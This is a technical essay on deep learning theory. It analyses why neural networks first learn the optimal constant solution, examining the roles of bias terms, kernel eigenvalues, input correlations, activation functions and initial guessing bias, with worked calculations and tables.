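The constant mode is also the strongest mode of Σʸˣ. No mode of YXᵀ can be stronger than the square root of the product of the largest eigenvalues of XᵀX and YᵀY, and the constant mode reaches this limit because it has the largest eigenvalue in both matrices.

Rubruck and colleagues apply the theorem to the eight-input task, but with the tree above, the task does not meet the theorem's premises. YᵀY contains zeros, since inputs in different halves share no labels, and the constant pattern has the same eigenvalue, 7, as the top split. The conclusion still holds because the bias term breaks the tie. With this extra feature, the entries of XᵀX are 2 on the diagonal and 1 elsewhere, so the constant pattern alone has the largest eigenvalue, 9. A weaker premise would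 be enough, namely that the constant pattern has the largest eigenvalue in both matrices, with a tie allowed in one of them.

Because the constant mode and the top split tie without a bias term, the bias term alone gives the constant mode its lead in this task. Adding a label shared by all eight inputs would raise the constant pattern's label eigenvalue from 7 to 15 and its strength without a bias term from 0.33 to 0.48, putting it ahead of the top split. Linear networks without bias terms show no early OCS phase, which is consistent with a tree that has no such label.

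Equal row sums are a strong assumption. In a dataset of 100 examples with one label each, 80 from one class and 20 from another, the rows of YᵀY sum to 80 for the common class and 20 for the rare one, so the constant pattern is not an eigenvector. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the simplest case of unbalanced classes, where the OCS is easiest to recognise.

The theorem also doesn't cover the small example that Rubruck and colleagues solve exactly, in which one of two inputs is twice as common as the other. They give the rare input two labels to make the mathematics work. If the common input has one label, the strongest mode in a network with an input bias term is not quite constant, with a value of 1 on the common input and 0.73 on the rare one. When the network has learned only this mode, its output for the common label is 0.79 on the common input and 0.58 on the rare one, compared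 with 0.67 at the OCS. On the rare input, the outputs for its own two labels are only 0.21 each, so the network gives it the wrong label, as it would at the OCS. The phase can therefore still occur approximately when the theorem's premises fail.

### Input and output bias terms

The calculation so far used an input bias term. Most networks also have an output bias term, so that

ŷ = W²(W¹x + b¹) + b².

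Under gradient flow, b² changes at a rate equal to the average error, the mean of y − ŷ over the training set. The rate for b¹ is this error multiplied by the transpose of W². If the weights in W² are small, b¹ changes slowly at first. Its effect on the output is slower still, because W² also multiplies b¹ in computing the output. If W² has size 0.01, the input bias term initially moves the output roughly 10,000 times more slowly than the output bias term does.

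For this reason, an output bias term leads to an early OCS phase under much weaker conditions than Theorem 1 requires. Suppose a two-layer network starts with weights of size ε and bias terms at zero. As long as the weights are small, its output is nearly b² for every input. The network then behaves like one whose only parameter is an output bias term, so b² is 95% of the way to the mean label at t = 3, whatever the inputs are.

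The weights have to wait. Each layer's weights grow at a rate proportional to the other layer's weights, multiplied by the average of (y − ŷ)xᵀ. While ŷ is close to b², this average is

C + (ȳ − b²)x̄ᵀ,

where C is the covariance between labels and inputs. The second part fades as b² approaches ȳ, so over the whole phase it can enlarge the weights by at most a fixed factor. After that, only the covariance drives them. If its strongest mode has strength s, the weights need a time of about ln(1/ε)/s to reach a size near 1. Smaller initial weights make this wait longer, but they don't slow the output bias term.

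So for any finite dataset with a non-zero mean label, if the initial weights are small enough, the output bias reaches the OCS while the weights are still close to zero. This does not depend on equal row sums, positive similarities or any other symmetry. With more than two layers, the weights stay small for even longer, because each layer's growth is then proportional to a product of several small weights. At the end of this phase, the network is near a saddle point, where the gradient is almost zero although the loss can still fall.

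The data determine how small the initial weights must be. With ε = 0.01 and s = 1, the wait is about 4.6 time units, and the output bias term covers 99% of the distance in that time. With s = 10, the wait is only 0.46 units, and the bias term covers 37%. Large inputs can therefore hide the phase even in a network with ordinary small initial weights.

The neural tangent kernel shows the same contrast at the start of training. With several outputs, it measures how far an error in output n on example j moves output m on example i, and each parameter again contributes the product of its two effects:

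- The output bias term has a separate component for each output. A component changes its own output at rate 1, for every example, and leaves the others alone. Its contribution is 1 if m = n and 0 otherwise, for all pairs of examples.
- A component of the input bias term changes output m in proportion to the weight that connects them in W². Summed over the hidden units, this gives the entries of W²(W²)ᵀ, again for all pairs of examples. In a wide network with random weights of scale σ, this matrix is close to σ² times the identity.
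- The two weight matrices each contribute σ² times the dot product xᵢ·xⱼ if m = n, and roughly nothing otherwise.

Together, the kernel for each output is

K = 2σ²XᵀX + (σ² + 1)11ᵀ,

where 11ᵀ is the N × N matrix of ones, and different outputs do not affect one another.

The paper's version differs only in the output bias term, where it has a matrix of ones between the outputs and this derivation has the identity. With a matrix of ones, an error in one output would shift all the outputs equally. In the eight-input task, all 14 outputs would start rising at the same rate, although their targets under the OCS are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. The matrix of ones also disagrees with the paper's own equation for the output bias term, in which each output changes according to its own error. Correcting it to the identity doesn't change the main conclusion, but the bias term needs this correction to learn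 a separate frequency for each label.

For the eight-input task, the kernel gives these initial learning speeds:

| Bias terms | Constant mode | Every other mode | Ratio at σ = 1 | Ratio at σ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2σ² | 2σ² | 1 | 1 |
| Input only | 10σ² | 2σ² | 5 | 5 |
| Output only | 2σ² + 8 | 2σ² | 5 | 401 |
| Both | 10σ² + 8 | 2σ² | 9 | 405 |

The advantage from an input bias term does not depend on the size of the initial weights, because the term's effect on the output shrinks with them, while the advantage from an output bias term grows as the weights get smaller. Both results apply only at the start of training, since the kernel changes as the weights grow.

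### A network with a bias term but no early phase

A bias term does not guarantee that a network learns the average first. Consider a single-layer model with one input, ŷ = wx + b, and suppose the inputs have mean 0 and variance 1. Gradient flow gives

db/dt = ȳ − b and dw/dt = cov(x, y) − w.

The mean and the slope approach their targets at exactly the same speed. This also holds with many inputs if they are centred and whitened, so that each has mean 0 and variance 1 and no two are correlated. In Saxe and colleagues' solution for single-layer networks, every mode then has the same speed, and the bias term is one more feature of the same size.

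Take two examples: x = 1 with label 1, and x = −1 with label 0. The OCS is 0.5. Three linear networks, all with a bias term, learn these examples in different ways. In the two-layer networks, the modes start at 0.001, and the table gives the outputs when their average reaches 0.475, or 95% of the OCS:

| Network | Time | Output for x = 1 | Output for x = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | 3.0 | 0.95 | 0 |
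| Two layers, input bias term | 6.7 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Two layers, output bias term | 3.0 | 0.49 | 0.46 |

Only the last network has an early OCS phase. In the single-layer network, the mean and the slope grow together, so the output for x = −1 stays at zero. A second layer with an input bias term doesn't change this, because a network with one output has only one mode, which contains the mean and the slope in equal parts. The output bias term separates them because it bypasses the small weights that slow the slope's growth.

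The scale of the input can reverse the order in which the network learns the mean and the slope. If the inputs are 10 and −10 instead of 1 and −1, the single-layer network learns the slope 100 times as fast as the mean. The outputs first move to about 0.5 and −0.5, and their average rises only afterwards. If the inputs are 0.1 and −0.1, the network learns the slope 100 times more slowly than the mean, and a clear early OCS phase appears. The labels and the network are the same in all these cases, so changing the units of measurement alone can create or remove the phase.

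### Trained networks on unfamiliar inputs

The average that a bias term learns early can stay in the network to the end of training. In the eight-input task, a linear network with an input bias term and very small initial weights ends up with the smallest overall weights that fit the labels. These minimise |β|² + Σ|yᵢ − β|², where β is what the bias term contributes to the output and yᵢ − β is what input i contributes. The minimum is at β = (8/9)ȳ. If this network is then given a ninth input with its own position, which never occurred in training, the output is 8/9 of the OCS because the weights for that position are still close to zero. With an output bias term and very small initial weights, the output would be nearly the whole OCS.

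Kang and colleagues found similar behaviour in much larger trained networks. As inputs became less like the training data, predictions tended to move towards the OCS. They trained on eight datasets and tested each network on a changed version of its data:

| Training data | Unfamiliar inputs |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | Artificially corrupted images |
| ImageNet photographs (200 classes) | Artistic renditions and sketches |
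| OfficeHome product pictures | Ordinary photographs, clip art and art |
| Living-17 (living things) | New subtypes of the same classes |
| Non-living-26 (objects) | New subtypes of the same classes |
| Skin lesion images | Patients from other countries |
| UTKFace portraits, labelled by age | Blurred portraits |
| Amazon reviews | Reviews by other users |

The researchers used convolutional networks for the images and DistilBERT, a small transformer language model, for the reviews. To measure how unfamiliar a test set was, they trained a simple classifier to tell it from the training data. A score of 0.5 meant the classifier could not separate the two, and a score of 1 meant it separated them perfectly. They measured each prediction's distance from the OCS before averaging, so that a fully trained network would not be mistaken for one with constant output. The distance tended to fall as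 the score rose, under cross-entropy, squared error and a loss for which the network predicts both a mean and a spread.

The networks that predicted a spread gave larger values for unfamiliar inputs, as the OCS requires. This helps to rule out the simpler explanation that unfamiliar inputs just make all outputs smaller. A classifier with balanced classes would give equal probabilities under either explanation, because shrinking its scores towards zero makes its probabilities equal, and equal probabilities are also the OCS.

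According to Kang and colleagues, the drift occurs because trained weight matrices respond mainly to a few directions in the space of internal features. The features of unfamiliar inputs lie partly outside these directions, so the signal shrinks as it passes through the later layers, and the remaining output comes mostly from the bias terms. To isolate the effect of the bias terms, the researchers set the signal at a late layer to zero and computed the output from the rest of the network. This output closely matched the OCS for both a cross-entropy and a squared-error model. The signal shrank in the same way in networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

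Their mathematical account of the bias terms is weaker than these measurements. For a two-class network with a bias term only at the output, they prove that this term ends up proportional to the sum of the labels (+1 or −1) of the training examples closest to the decision boundary. This sum reflects the label frequencies only if the examples near the boundary have the same mix of labels as the whole training set. If 80% of the examples belonged to one class but the boundary examples were evenly split between the classes, the bias term would be zero.

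Early in training, the input contributes little to the output because the weights are small. After training, unfamiliar inputs also contribute little because the weights pass on little of their signal. In both cases, the bias terms determine most of the output. However, Kang and colleagues examined trained networks, so their results do not show when the bias terms came to encode the OCS.

Kang and colleagues also report two exceptions. In the first, they altered MNIST digits by a standard method for misleading a classifier. The altered images were less familiar than the originals, but the predictions were further from the OCS, and the internal signal was larger at every layer. In the second, they added speckled noise to the UTKFace portraits. More noise raised the predicted ages and moved them away from the OCS. They suggest that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of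 wrinkles. The bias terms therefore take over only if an unfamiliar input produces a weak signal inside the network.

The selection of reviews may itself have also brought the Amazon predictions closer to the OCS. To increase the difference from the training data, the researchers kept only the reviews that the network had misclassified, and networks tend to be less confident about their mistakes.

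Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, narrow the conditions under which the effect holds. They measured small networks with one input that predict an unbounded number, and did not repeat the image and text experiments. The networks had a single hidden layer with a smooth activation function similar to max(0, x), and they learned to compute x² from inputs between −3 and 3. Outside this range, the outputs of 14 of the 15 networks grew without limit in both directions. One of them returned about 1,100 at x = 200, where the right answer is 40,000 and the mean training label is about 3.

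Rocha and colleagues conclude that returning to the OCS is a property of networks with bounded outputs, normalisation layers (which keep internal signals at a standard size) or inputs with many dimensions. Normalisation is probably not essential, because Kang and colleagues saw the same shrinking signals in MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks without it. Boundedness matters because if the input-dependent part of the output grows with the size of the input, a large enough input will outweigh any bias term. This also applies to linear networks. In the fifteenth network, all the weights on the input happened to be positive, so its hidden units output zero for very negative inputs and the network's output returned to the output bias term.

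## Networks without bias terms: correlated inputs and activation functions

Removing bias terms removes the early OCS phase in linear networks on the eight-input task, but not in image classifiers, so bias terms are not the only cause of the phase. Rubruck and colleagues trained their convolutional network without bias terms on the hierarchical task with ordinary MNIST digits. Its outputs still moved strongly towards the OCS before it learned the task, much like those of a linear network with bias terms.

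The researchers then placed each digit class in its own region of a larger image, so that a 3 and a 7, for example, never had ink in the same place. Images from different classes therefore had a dot product of zero, while images of the same class still overlapped. On these images, the network without bias terms did not move towards the OCS and behaved like a linear network without bias terms.

The early OCS phase can therefore occur without bias terms. The network's other layers are not enough to produce it on their own, though, because the phase disappeared when the images changed.

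The comparison has two weaknesses. The paper shows only these networks' distance to the OCS, not their outputs for single inputs. Separating the digits also changes more than their overlap. Eight digit-sized regions need about eight times as many pixels, most of each picture is blank, and the first fully connected layer probably receives many more inputs. A control with all digits in the same region of an equally large picture would isolate the effect of overlap, but the paper does not report one.

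### Why ordinary images act like a bias term

Split each input into the mean image μ and a deviation from it, so that xᵢ = μ + zᵢ. A first layer with weights W then computes

Wxᵢ = Wμ + Wzᵢ.

The term Wμ is the same for every image, so it acts as a bias term that gradient descent can adjust through the ordinary weights. The mean image also adds |μ|² to every entry of the similarity matrix XᵀX, as a constant feature of size |μ| would.

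This can give the constant mode a large lead even when any two images have little in common. Suppose each of d pixels is white (1) with probability 0.2 and otherwise black (0), independently of the others. The dot product of an image with itself is then about 0.2d, and with another image about 0.04d. For 100 large images, the constant mode has an eigenvalue of about 0.16d + 100 × 0.04d = 4.16d, while the other eigenvalues are near 0.16d. The constant mode's eigenvalue is about 26 times as large as the others because it adds up the small overlap across all 100 images.

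To check whether real images have this property, Rubruck and colleagues sampled 100 images from all ten MNIST classes and computed XᵀX from the raw pixels. One eigenvalue dominated, and its eigenvector was close to the constant pattern. They found similar results for CIFAR-10 and CelebA, but the separated digits had neither a dominant eigenvalue nor a nearly constant first eigenvector. These spectra describe the pixels, so they are only a rough guide to learning speeds in a convolutional network.

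If the constant pattern is an eigenvector of XᵀX, its eigenvalue is N|μ|². The other eigenvalues are N times the variances of the inputs along their main directions of variation. A non-zero mean image therefore gives the constant mode the largest eigenvalue only if |μ|² exceeds the largest of these variances. In the eight-input task, the mean input has 1/8 in every position, so |μ|² is 1/8. The variance in each of the other seven directions is also 1/8, so all eight eigenvalues are equal until a bias term breaks the tie.

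The separated digits also have a non-zero mean image, but XᵀX consists of one block for each class, with zeros everywhere else. Each block has its own leading pattern, which is zero on all other classes. If these patterns had equal eigenvalues, the constant pattern would share that eigenvalue with the differences between classes. If one class has a larger eigenvalue than the rest, for example because its digits contain more ink, the first eigenvector lies entirely within that class.

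*Principal Components Bias in Over-parameterized Linear Models* (2021) supports the general rule that networks learn first along the directions in which the data are largest. The paper extends this rule from linear networks to the start of training in a two-layer network with ReLU activations, max(0, x). The extension requires that inputs x and −x be equally likely. Such inputs have zero mean, so the result covers the order in which the network learns the other directions, but not its earlier learning of the mean.

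### The symmetry argument and its limits

Rubruck and colleagues suggest that an approximate symmetry in natural data makes the constant pattern an eigenvector. This requires equal row sums, which occur if every example has the same set of similarities to the other examples. They prove this for inputs spread uniformly over a sphere, with similarities that do not change under rotation, and for examples placed at the ends of a regular tree, as in the hierarchical task. They expect many datasets to have such a symmetry approximately, and note that it is sufficient but not necessary.

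However, symmetry does not explain why the eigenvalue is large. Inputs spread uniformly over a sphere around the origin have a mean of zero, so the constant pattern is still an eigenvector of XᵀX, but its eigenvalue is zero, the smallest possible. A linear network without bias terms would therefore never learn it.

The symmetry argument also leaves out the fact that raw images have no negative pixel values, so the dot product of any two images is zero or positive. If all the dot products are positive, then by the Perron–Frobenius theorem the entries of the leading eigenvector share one sign. An approximate symmetry then makes these entries roughly equal. They are not exactly equal because the row sums of the dot-product matrix vary. The sum of row i is N times the dot product of xᵢ with the mean image. A thick 0 may have a larger dot product with the mean image than a thin 1 does, in which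 case early outputs should be somewhat larger for the 0.

### What centring the inputs should do

Centring means subtracting the mean image from every input. The centred inputs sum to zero, so the constant pattern has an eigenvalue of exactly zero. In a linear network without bias terms, the average output is the network's output for the mean input, so it stays at zero throughout training and the network can't reach a non-zero OCS. If the network has bias terms, they become the only source of the constant mode.

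Many programs only subtract a single number from all pixels of a colour channel. The middle of the picture may still be brighter than the corners on average, which leaves a non-zero mean image. Rubruck and colleagues normalised the CelebA images before training and still saw the outputs approach the OCS, but they did not compare this with training on unnormalised or fully centred images.

Centring should have less effect in a nonlinear network, because the activation function can give the hidden units a common signal even if the inputs have none.

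### Activation functions with a positive average

A ReLU unit outputs either zero or a positive number. Its average output over random weights is therefore positive for every non-zero input, so even two inputs with nothing in common produce overlapping hidden activity. This overlap acts like a constant feature for the output weights.

Bietti and Mairal (2019), in *On the Inductive Bias of Neural Tangent Kernels*, give the exact kernel for a wide two-layer ReLU network without bias terms,

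f(x) = √(2/m) Σⱼ vⱼ max(0, wⱼ·x),

where m is the number of hidden units and all weights start as independent standard normal numbers. The kernel has two parts:

K(x, x′) = 2(x·x′) P(w·x > 0 and w·x′ > 0) + 2 E[max(0, w·x) max(0, w·x′)].

The first part comes from training the hidden weights, and the second from training the output weights. P and E are the probability and the average over random w.

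For an input of length 1 compared with itself, the first part is 2 × 1 × ½ = 1. The second part is also 1, because the average of max(0, z)² over a standard normal z is ½. The diagonal entries are therefore 1 + 1 = 2.

For two orthogonal inputs, x·x′ = 0, so the first part is zero. w·x and w·x′ are then independent standard normals, so max(0, w·x) and max(0, w·x′) each have an average of 1/√(2π). The second part is therefore 2 × 1/(2π) = 1/π, or about 0.318.

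With eight orthogonal inputs of length 1, the constant mode has eigenvalue 2 + 7/π ≈ 4.23, and the other seven modes each have eigenvalue 2 − 1/π ≈ 1.68. So the ReLU network learns the average about 2.5 times as fast as the other modes, even though it has no bias terms and the inputs share no features. This advantage comes entirely from training the output weights, because the network would learn all eight modes at the same speed if only the hidden weights were trainable.

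The same calculation works for other activation functions. For orthogonal inputs of length 1, the kernel is proportional to the square of the average activation. An odd function such as tanh takes opposite values at z and −z, so its average is zero, and so is the kernel. The tanh kernel in *First Learn, Then Memorize* (2026), E[tanh(z₁) tanh(z₂)], includes only the part from the output weights. The part from the hidden weights is also zero for orthogonal inputs, because it contains the factor x·x′.

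The table shows the results of the calculation for eight orthogonal inputs in a wide two-layer network without bias terms. The last column shows how far the other modes have progressed when the constant mode is 95% of the way to its target.

| Activation function | Average activation | Kernel, same input | Kernel, different inputs | Speed of constant mode relative to others | Progress of other modes |
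|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (linear) | 0 | 2.00 | 0 | 1 | 95% |
| tanh | 0 | 0.86 | 0 | 1 | 95% |
| ReLU | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.32 | 2.5 | 70% |
| Sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−z)) | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.25 | 24 | 12% |

ReLU helps the network learn the average output faster, but with eight inputs the effect is too weak to produce a clear early OCS phase. In the hierarchical task, if all outputs start at zero, the output for a top-level label would rise to only 0.16 on inputs that don't have the label, compared with the OCS value of 0.5, and then fall back. This effect grows with the number of inputs. With 100 orthogonal inputs, the network would learn the constant mode about 20 times as fast as the others.

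### Evidence from wide and trained networks

Karakida, Akaho and Amari (2019), in *The Normalization Method for Alleviating Pathological Sharpness in Wide Neural Networks*, proved a more general result for deep networks with random weights and random zero-mean inputs. They call a network "non-centered" if it has bias terms, an activation function with a non-zero average, or both. They studied the Fisher information matrix, which has the same non-zero eigenvalues as the kernel matrix, up to a constant factor. In a wide non-centered network, the leading eigenvectors of the Fisher information matrix are the average gradients of each output. Moving the parameters along one of these eigenvectors shifts the average of the corresponding output.

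The largest eigenvalue grows in proportion to the width of the network. Subtracting the mean output in the last layer stopped this growth in experiments where the number of examples equalled the width. The ReLU networks in these experiments had no bias terms and their inputs had no common mean, so the large eigenvalue must have come from the activation function.

*Neural Tangent Kernels and Fisher Information Matrices for Simple ReLU Networks* (2025) gives the size of this effect for two-layer ReLU networks without bias terms, on zero-mean Gaussian inputs with d features. For the output weights, the leading eigenvalue is about (2d + 1)/(4π), while linear functions of the input have eigenvalue 1/4. With 100 features, the leading eigenvalue is about 16.

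The leading mode is not exactly constant in such networks. Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers*, approximate the ReLU kernel for nearly orthogonal inputs as

K ≈ αXXᵀ + βrrᵀ + γD,

where the rows of X are now the inputs, r lists their lengths, D is a diagonal matrix and α, β and γ are positive numbers. The term rrᵀ favours the constant pattern only if all inputs have about the same length. A ReLU network without bias terms also doubles its output when the input doubles, so it can't give the same non-zero output to a dim and a bright copy of one picture.

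Lyu and colleagues also show that gated linear units, which are common in large language models, nearly remove this term. These units multiply each hidden activation by a second linear function of the input. As a result, every kernel entry is multiplied by roughly xᵢ·xⱼ/d, so the entries for orthogonal inputs disappear and the largest eigenvalue shrinks by a factor of order d. Changing the hidden layer can therefore create or remove the tendency to learn the average first, even on the same data.

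*Explaining Near-Zero Hessian Eigenvalues Through Approximate Symmetries in Neural Networks* (Kühn and Rosenow, 2026) reports the same effect in the curvature of the loss. A linear network with three outputs had 60 directions with non-zero curvature. Replacing the linear units with ReLU added three large eigenvalues, one for each output, which the paper attributes to the positive average activation. A three-layer ReLU network without bias terms, trained on CIFAR-10 to 53% accuracy, had nine of these large eigenvalues, one fewer than the number of classes, because adding the same number to all ten scores does not change the loss. The measurements come from the end of training, so they confirm the mechanism on real images but not its timing.

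A large constant eigenvalue need not matter for long. In *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) study a model where the kernel's value for orthogonal inputs sets the size of the constant term. They show that this term has no effect on the error rates at any fixed time after the start of training, in the limit where the numbers of examples and features grow together. Their labels are +1 and −1 in equal numbers on average, so the network has almost no mean to learn.

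ReLU also doesn't always change how a network learns. According to *When Are Bias-Free ReLU Networks Effectively Linear Networks?* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2024), two-layer ReLU networks without bias terms learn exactly as linear networks do if the data meet certain symmetry conditions. ReLU is the sum of z/2 and |z|/2, and only the second part has a positive average. The network doesn't benefit from that part if it isn't needed to fit the data.

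### A conflict with the separated digits

The kernel calculation does not fit the separated-digit experiment well. Both concern ReLU networks without bias terms on inputs that are orthogonal between classes. The calculation predicts some preference for the average, but Rubruck and colleagues saw none. A brief rise to 0.16 might be hard to notice in a curve of average distances, but the experiment also differs from the calculation in several other ways:

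- **Samples per class.** The calculation uses one image for each class, while the experiment used many. Suppose images of the same class have a cosine similarity (the dot product divided by both lengths) of 0.5. The constant mode is then 5.1 times as fast as the differences between classes, and the predicted rise grows from 0.16 to 0.27. This makes the conflict worse.
- **Depth.** The experimental network had five hidden layers, not one. With the formula that Bietti and Mairal give for deeper, fully connected networks, five hidden layers raise the constant mode's lead from 2.5 to 4.4. This also makes the conflict worse.
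- **Convolution.** Without bias terms, a filter outputs zero on a blank region. Digits in separate regions therefore stay separate through the convolutional layers, and the common signal can arise only in the two fully connected hidden layers. A rough version of the kernel calculation, without pooling across regions, then gives a lead of about 2.0 instead of 4.4.
- **Finite width and weight scale.** The calculation assumes very wide layers whose weights barely move. In a narrower network, or one with smaller initial weights, the hidden units can change direction early in training, and the kernel changes with them.

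*Gradient flow dynamics of shallow ReLU networks for square loss* (Boursier, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion, 2022) analyses two-layer ReLU networks trained with squared error on orthogonal inputs, starting from very small weights. While the weights are still tiny, the important hidden units turn towards either the sum of the inputs with positive labels, each weighted by its label, or the corresponding sum for negative labels. One group of units then grows and fits its labels, while the outputs for the other inputs stay near zero. The second group does the same later.

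In their example, the inputs are (−0.5, 1) and (2, 1), with labels −1 and 1. The second coordinate is always 1, so it acts as an input bias term. The network first fits the label 1 while its output for the first input stays near zero, and it begins to fit the label −1 only after about 11,000 steps. The average output therefore moves away from the OCS, which is 0, to about 0.5 before returning.

The same reasoning applies to labels of 1 and 0. An input with label 0 has almost no error at the start, so it barely affects the hidden units. The hidden units turn towards the inputs with label 1, which are orthogonal to the input with label 0, so its output stays near zero. We would expect the same from the separated digits if no early OCS phase occurs.

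However, Boursier and colleagues used initial weights of around one ten-millionth, while Rubruck and colleagues used a standard method that produces much larger ones. Small weights are therefore only a possible explanation. The separated-digit experiment didn't vary the weight scale, width, depth, type of layer or number of images per class, so it can't show which of these differences matters.

### Necessary and sufficient conditions

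Bias terms, inputs with a common component, and an activation function with a non-zero average can each cause a network to learn the constant mode first, but no single one is necessary. The convolutional network on ordinary MNIST learned it first without bias terms, and linear networks with bias terms do so with orthogonal inputs and no activation function.

A network without bias terms may be unable to go through the early phase of learning the optimal constant solution (OCS). If its activation function is odd, such as tanh, the network is itself an odd function, so f(−x) = −f(x). If the training set also contains −x for every input x, the outputs cancel in pairs and their average is always zero, so the network can never reach a non-zero OCS.

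The table shows the combined effect of correlated inputs and the activation function in a network without bias terms. It gives the speed at which a wide two-layer network learns the constant mode, divided by the speed at which it learns the other modes, for eight inputs of equal length. All pairs of inputs have the same cosine similarity, which becomes −1/7 after centring, whatever it was before.

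| Cosine similarity between inputs | Linear network | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|
| −1/7 (centred) | 0 | 1.8 |
| 0 (orthogonal) | 1 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 9 | 8.1 |

Centring the inputs stops a linear network from learning the average first, but a ReLU network still learns it slightly faster than the rest. The effects of correlated inputs and the activation function are not additive. At an input similarity of 0.5, the average's lead is slightly smaller in the ReLU network than in the linear one, because similar inputs activate different hidden units, which helps the network tell them apart.

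No source is sufficient on its own either. A single-layer network with a bias term has no early OCS phase on whitened inputs, and a common input mean doesn't produce one if the inputs vary more strongly in some other direction. The positive average of ReLU gives the average output only a modest lead when the inputs are few and orthogonal. An output bias term comes closest to being sufficient because it works for any finite dataset, but only if the mean label is nonzero and the initial weights are small enough. In every case, the initial outputs must also differ little between inputs.

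Bias terms can still affect a network that has other sources of the constant mode. *Bias-driven Alignment of Linear and ReLU Networks* reports that adding bias terms to ReLU networks makes their early learning more like that of linear networks, including on image classification.

An experiment could start with a tanh network without bias terms, trained on centred images, which should show little or no early OCS phase. It could then restore the mean image, replace tanh with ReLU and add bias terms, first one at a time and then together, to measure how much each contributes and how they interact. Rubruck and colleagues varied the bias terms and the overlap between images, but all their convolutional networks used ReLU.

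## Initial weights and the predictions of untrained networks

A fast constant mode brings the average output to the OCS early, but a network has an early OCS phase only if its outputs also hardly differ between inputs. Linear networks with small initial weights meet this condition because all their outputs start near zero. Image classifiers usually start with larger weights, yet some put nearly every picture in the same class before training.

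Francazi, Lucchi and Baity-Jesi (2024), in *Initial Guessing Bias*, named this effect and developed a theory of it. They passed CIFAR-10 photographs of cats and dogs through small untrained convolutional networks. Networks with tanh activations and average pooling, which replaces groups of neighbouring values with their mean, most often classified about half the pictures as dogs. Networks with ReLU and max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each group, most often classified either all or none of the pictures as dogs. The random seed determined which class a network favoured.

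### How random weights favour one class

The simplest case is a network with one wide hidden layer, no bias terms, and inputs whose features are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. Its score for class k is

Oₖ = Σⱼ wₖⱼhⱼ,

where hⱼ is the activation of hidden unit j. Under ReLU, every hidden unit has the same positive average h̄ over the dataset. The average score for class k is therefore h̄ Σⱼ wₖⱼ. A sum of random weights is almost never exactly zero, and it differs from class to class, so one class starts with an advantage on every input.

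Whether this advantage matters depends on how much the scores vary between inputs. Francazi and colleagues measure the bias by

γ = (variance of the average score over random initialisations) / (variance of the score over inputs).

In this network the weights cancel, which leaves γ = h̄²/Var(h). If the hidden units are ReLUs with standard normal inputs, h̄² is 1/(2π) and Var(h) is ½ − 1/(2π), so γ = 1/(π − 1), or about 0.47. With tanh instead, h̄ is zero, so γ is too.

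With two classes, the share of inputs that the untrained network puts in the first class is Φ(√γ z), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and z is a standard normal variable that depends only on the initial weights. If γ = 0, the share is always one half. If γ = 1, every share from 0 to 1 is equally likely, and if γ is very large, the share is nearly always close to 0 or 1.

Depth increases γ. After the first layer, the hidden activations of all inputs share a component, which the next weight matrix turns into a different offset for each unit. Units with a large positive offset are active for almost every input, and units with a large negative offset are active for almost none. Different inputs therefore activate more similar sets of units in deeper layers.

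Bassi, Baity-Jesi and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Meets Trainability*, make this precise by proving that γ/(1 + γ) equals c, the correlation between the scores of two different inputs over random weights. One ReLU layer gives unrelated inputs a correlation of 1/π. Each further layer changes c to

[√(1 − c²) + c(π − arccos c)]/π,

which is larger than c whenever c is below 1. For wide ReLU networks without bias terms, this gives:

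| Hidden layers | Correlation c | γ | Chance that one of two classes gets over 90% of inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.47 | 6% |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.98 | 19% |
| 3 | 0.60 | 1.5 | 30% |
| 5 | 0.74 | 2.8 | 44% |
| 10 | 0.87 | 6.8 | 62% |

The input-dependent share of the score's total variance is 1 − c. With ten layers this share is 13%, so differences between inputs are small compared with the part that all inputs share.

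### Pooling, preprocessing and attention

In a network with one hidden layer, initial guessing bias occurs if and only if the hidden activations, after any pooling, have a non-zero average over the data. Subtracting the right constant from ReLU therefore removes the bias. Max-pooling strengthens the bias because it raises the squared average of the activations much more than their variance. For groups of four ReLU units, the squared average rises from 0.16 to about 1.09, while the variance rises only from 0.34 to about 0.45, so their ratio γ rises from 0.47 to about 2.4. Max-pooling can also create the bias by itself, since γ is about 2.2 for groups of four linear units.

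Preprocessing matters because inputs with a non-zero mean share a common component before the first layer. In a linear network whose d input features have variance 1, shifting the inputs by a vector K gives γ = |K|²/d, so γ is 1 if every feature has a mean as large as its standard deviation. Scaling pixels to values between 0 and 1 thus causes a bias that centring would prevent. Depth only amplifies an existing bias. In ReLU networks, γ grows without limit as the depth, the size of the pooling groups or the input shift increases.

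The bias also occurs in partly untrained networks. When Francazi and colleagues put new random output layers on a pretrained image classifier, the bias was stronger with several new layers than with one.

An untrained transformer can strongly prefer one token even when that token doesn't rank first for most inputs. Li, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Are Born Biased*, gave untrained transformers 10,000 random token sequences and recorded the highest-scoring next token for each. In a GPT-2 model with 1.2 billion parameters, a single token ranked first for up to 10.2% of the sequences, while a uniform choice from the vocabulary of about 50,000 would give each token 0.002%. The favoured token changed with the random seed. They trace the preference to asymmetric activation functions and to attention, which averages information within a sequence. Longer sequences made the preference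 stronger.

The architecture made a large difference. The top token's share reached 6.75% in a smaller GPT-2 but never exceeded 0.09% in a LLaMA-2 model with the same depth and width. In the kernel calculation of Lyu and colleagues, gated linear units remove most of the common signal. LLaMA-2 uses these units, which is consistent with its weaker preference for the top token, although the two models also differ in other ways.

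### An arbitrary starting constant

Architecture and random weights can therefore make a network nearly ignore its input before training, but they can't make it output the OCS, because the network hasn't been trained on the labels yet. Suppose 80% of the labels are 1, and the random weights give every input a 95% probability of being a 0. The cross-entropy loss starts at 2.41 nats. Training can lower it to 0.50 nats by making the network predict the label frequencies for every input, even if the network doesn't learn to tell any two inputs apart.

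The common hidden activity that causes the initial preference also speeds up its correction. If only the output weights are trainable, the kernel entry for two inputs is the dot product of their hidden activations. For N unrelated inputs of equal length, it is proportional to 1 on the diagonal and c elsewhere. The constant mode then has eigenvalue 1 + (N − 1)c and the other modes have 1 − c, so the constant mode is faster by a factor of

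1 + Nγ.

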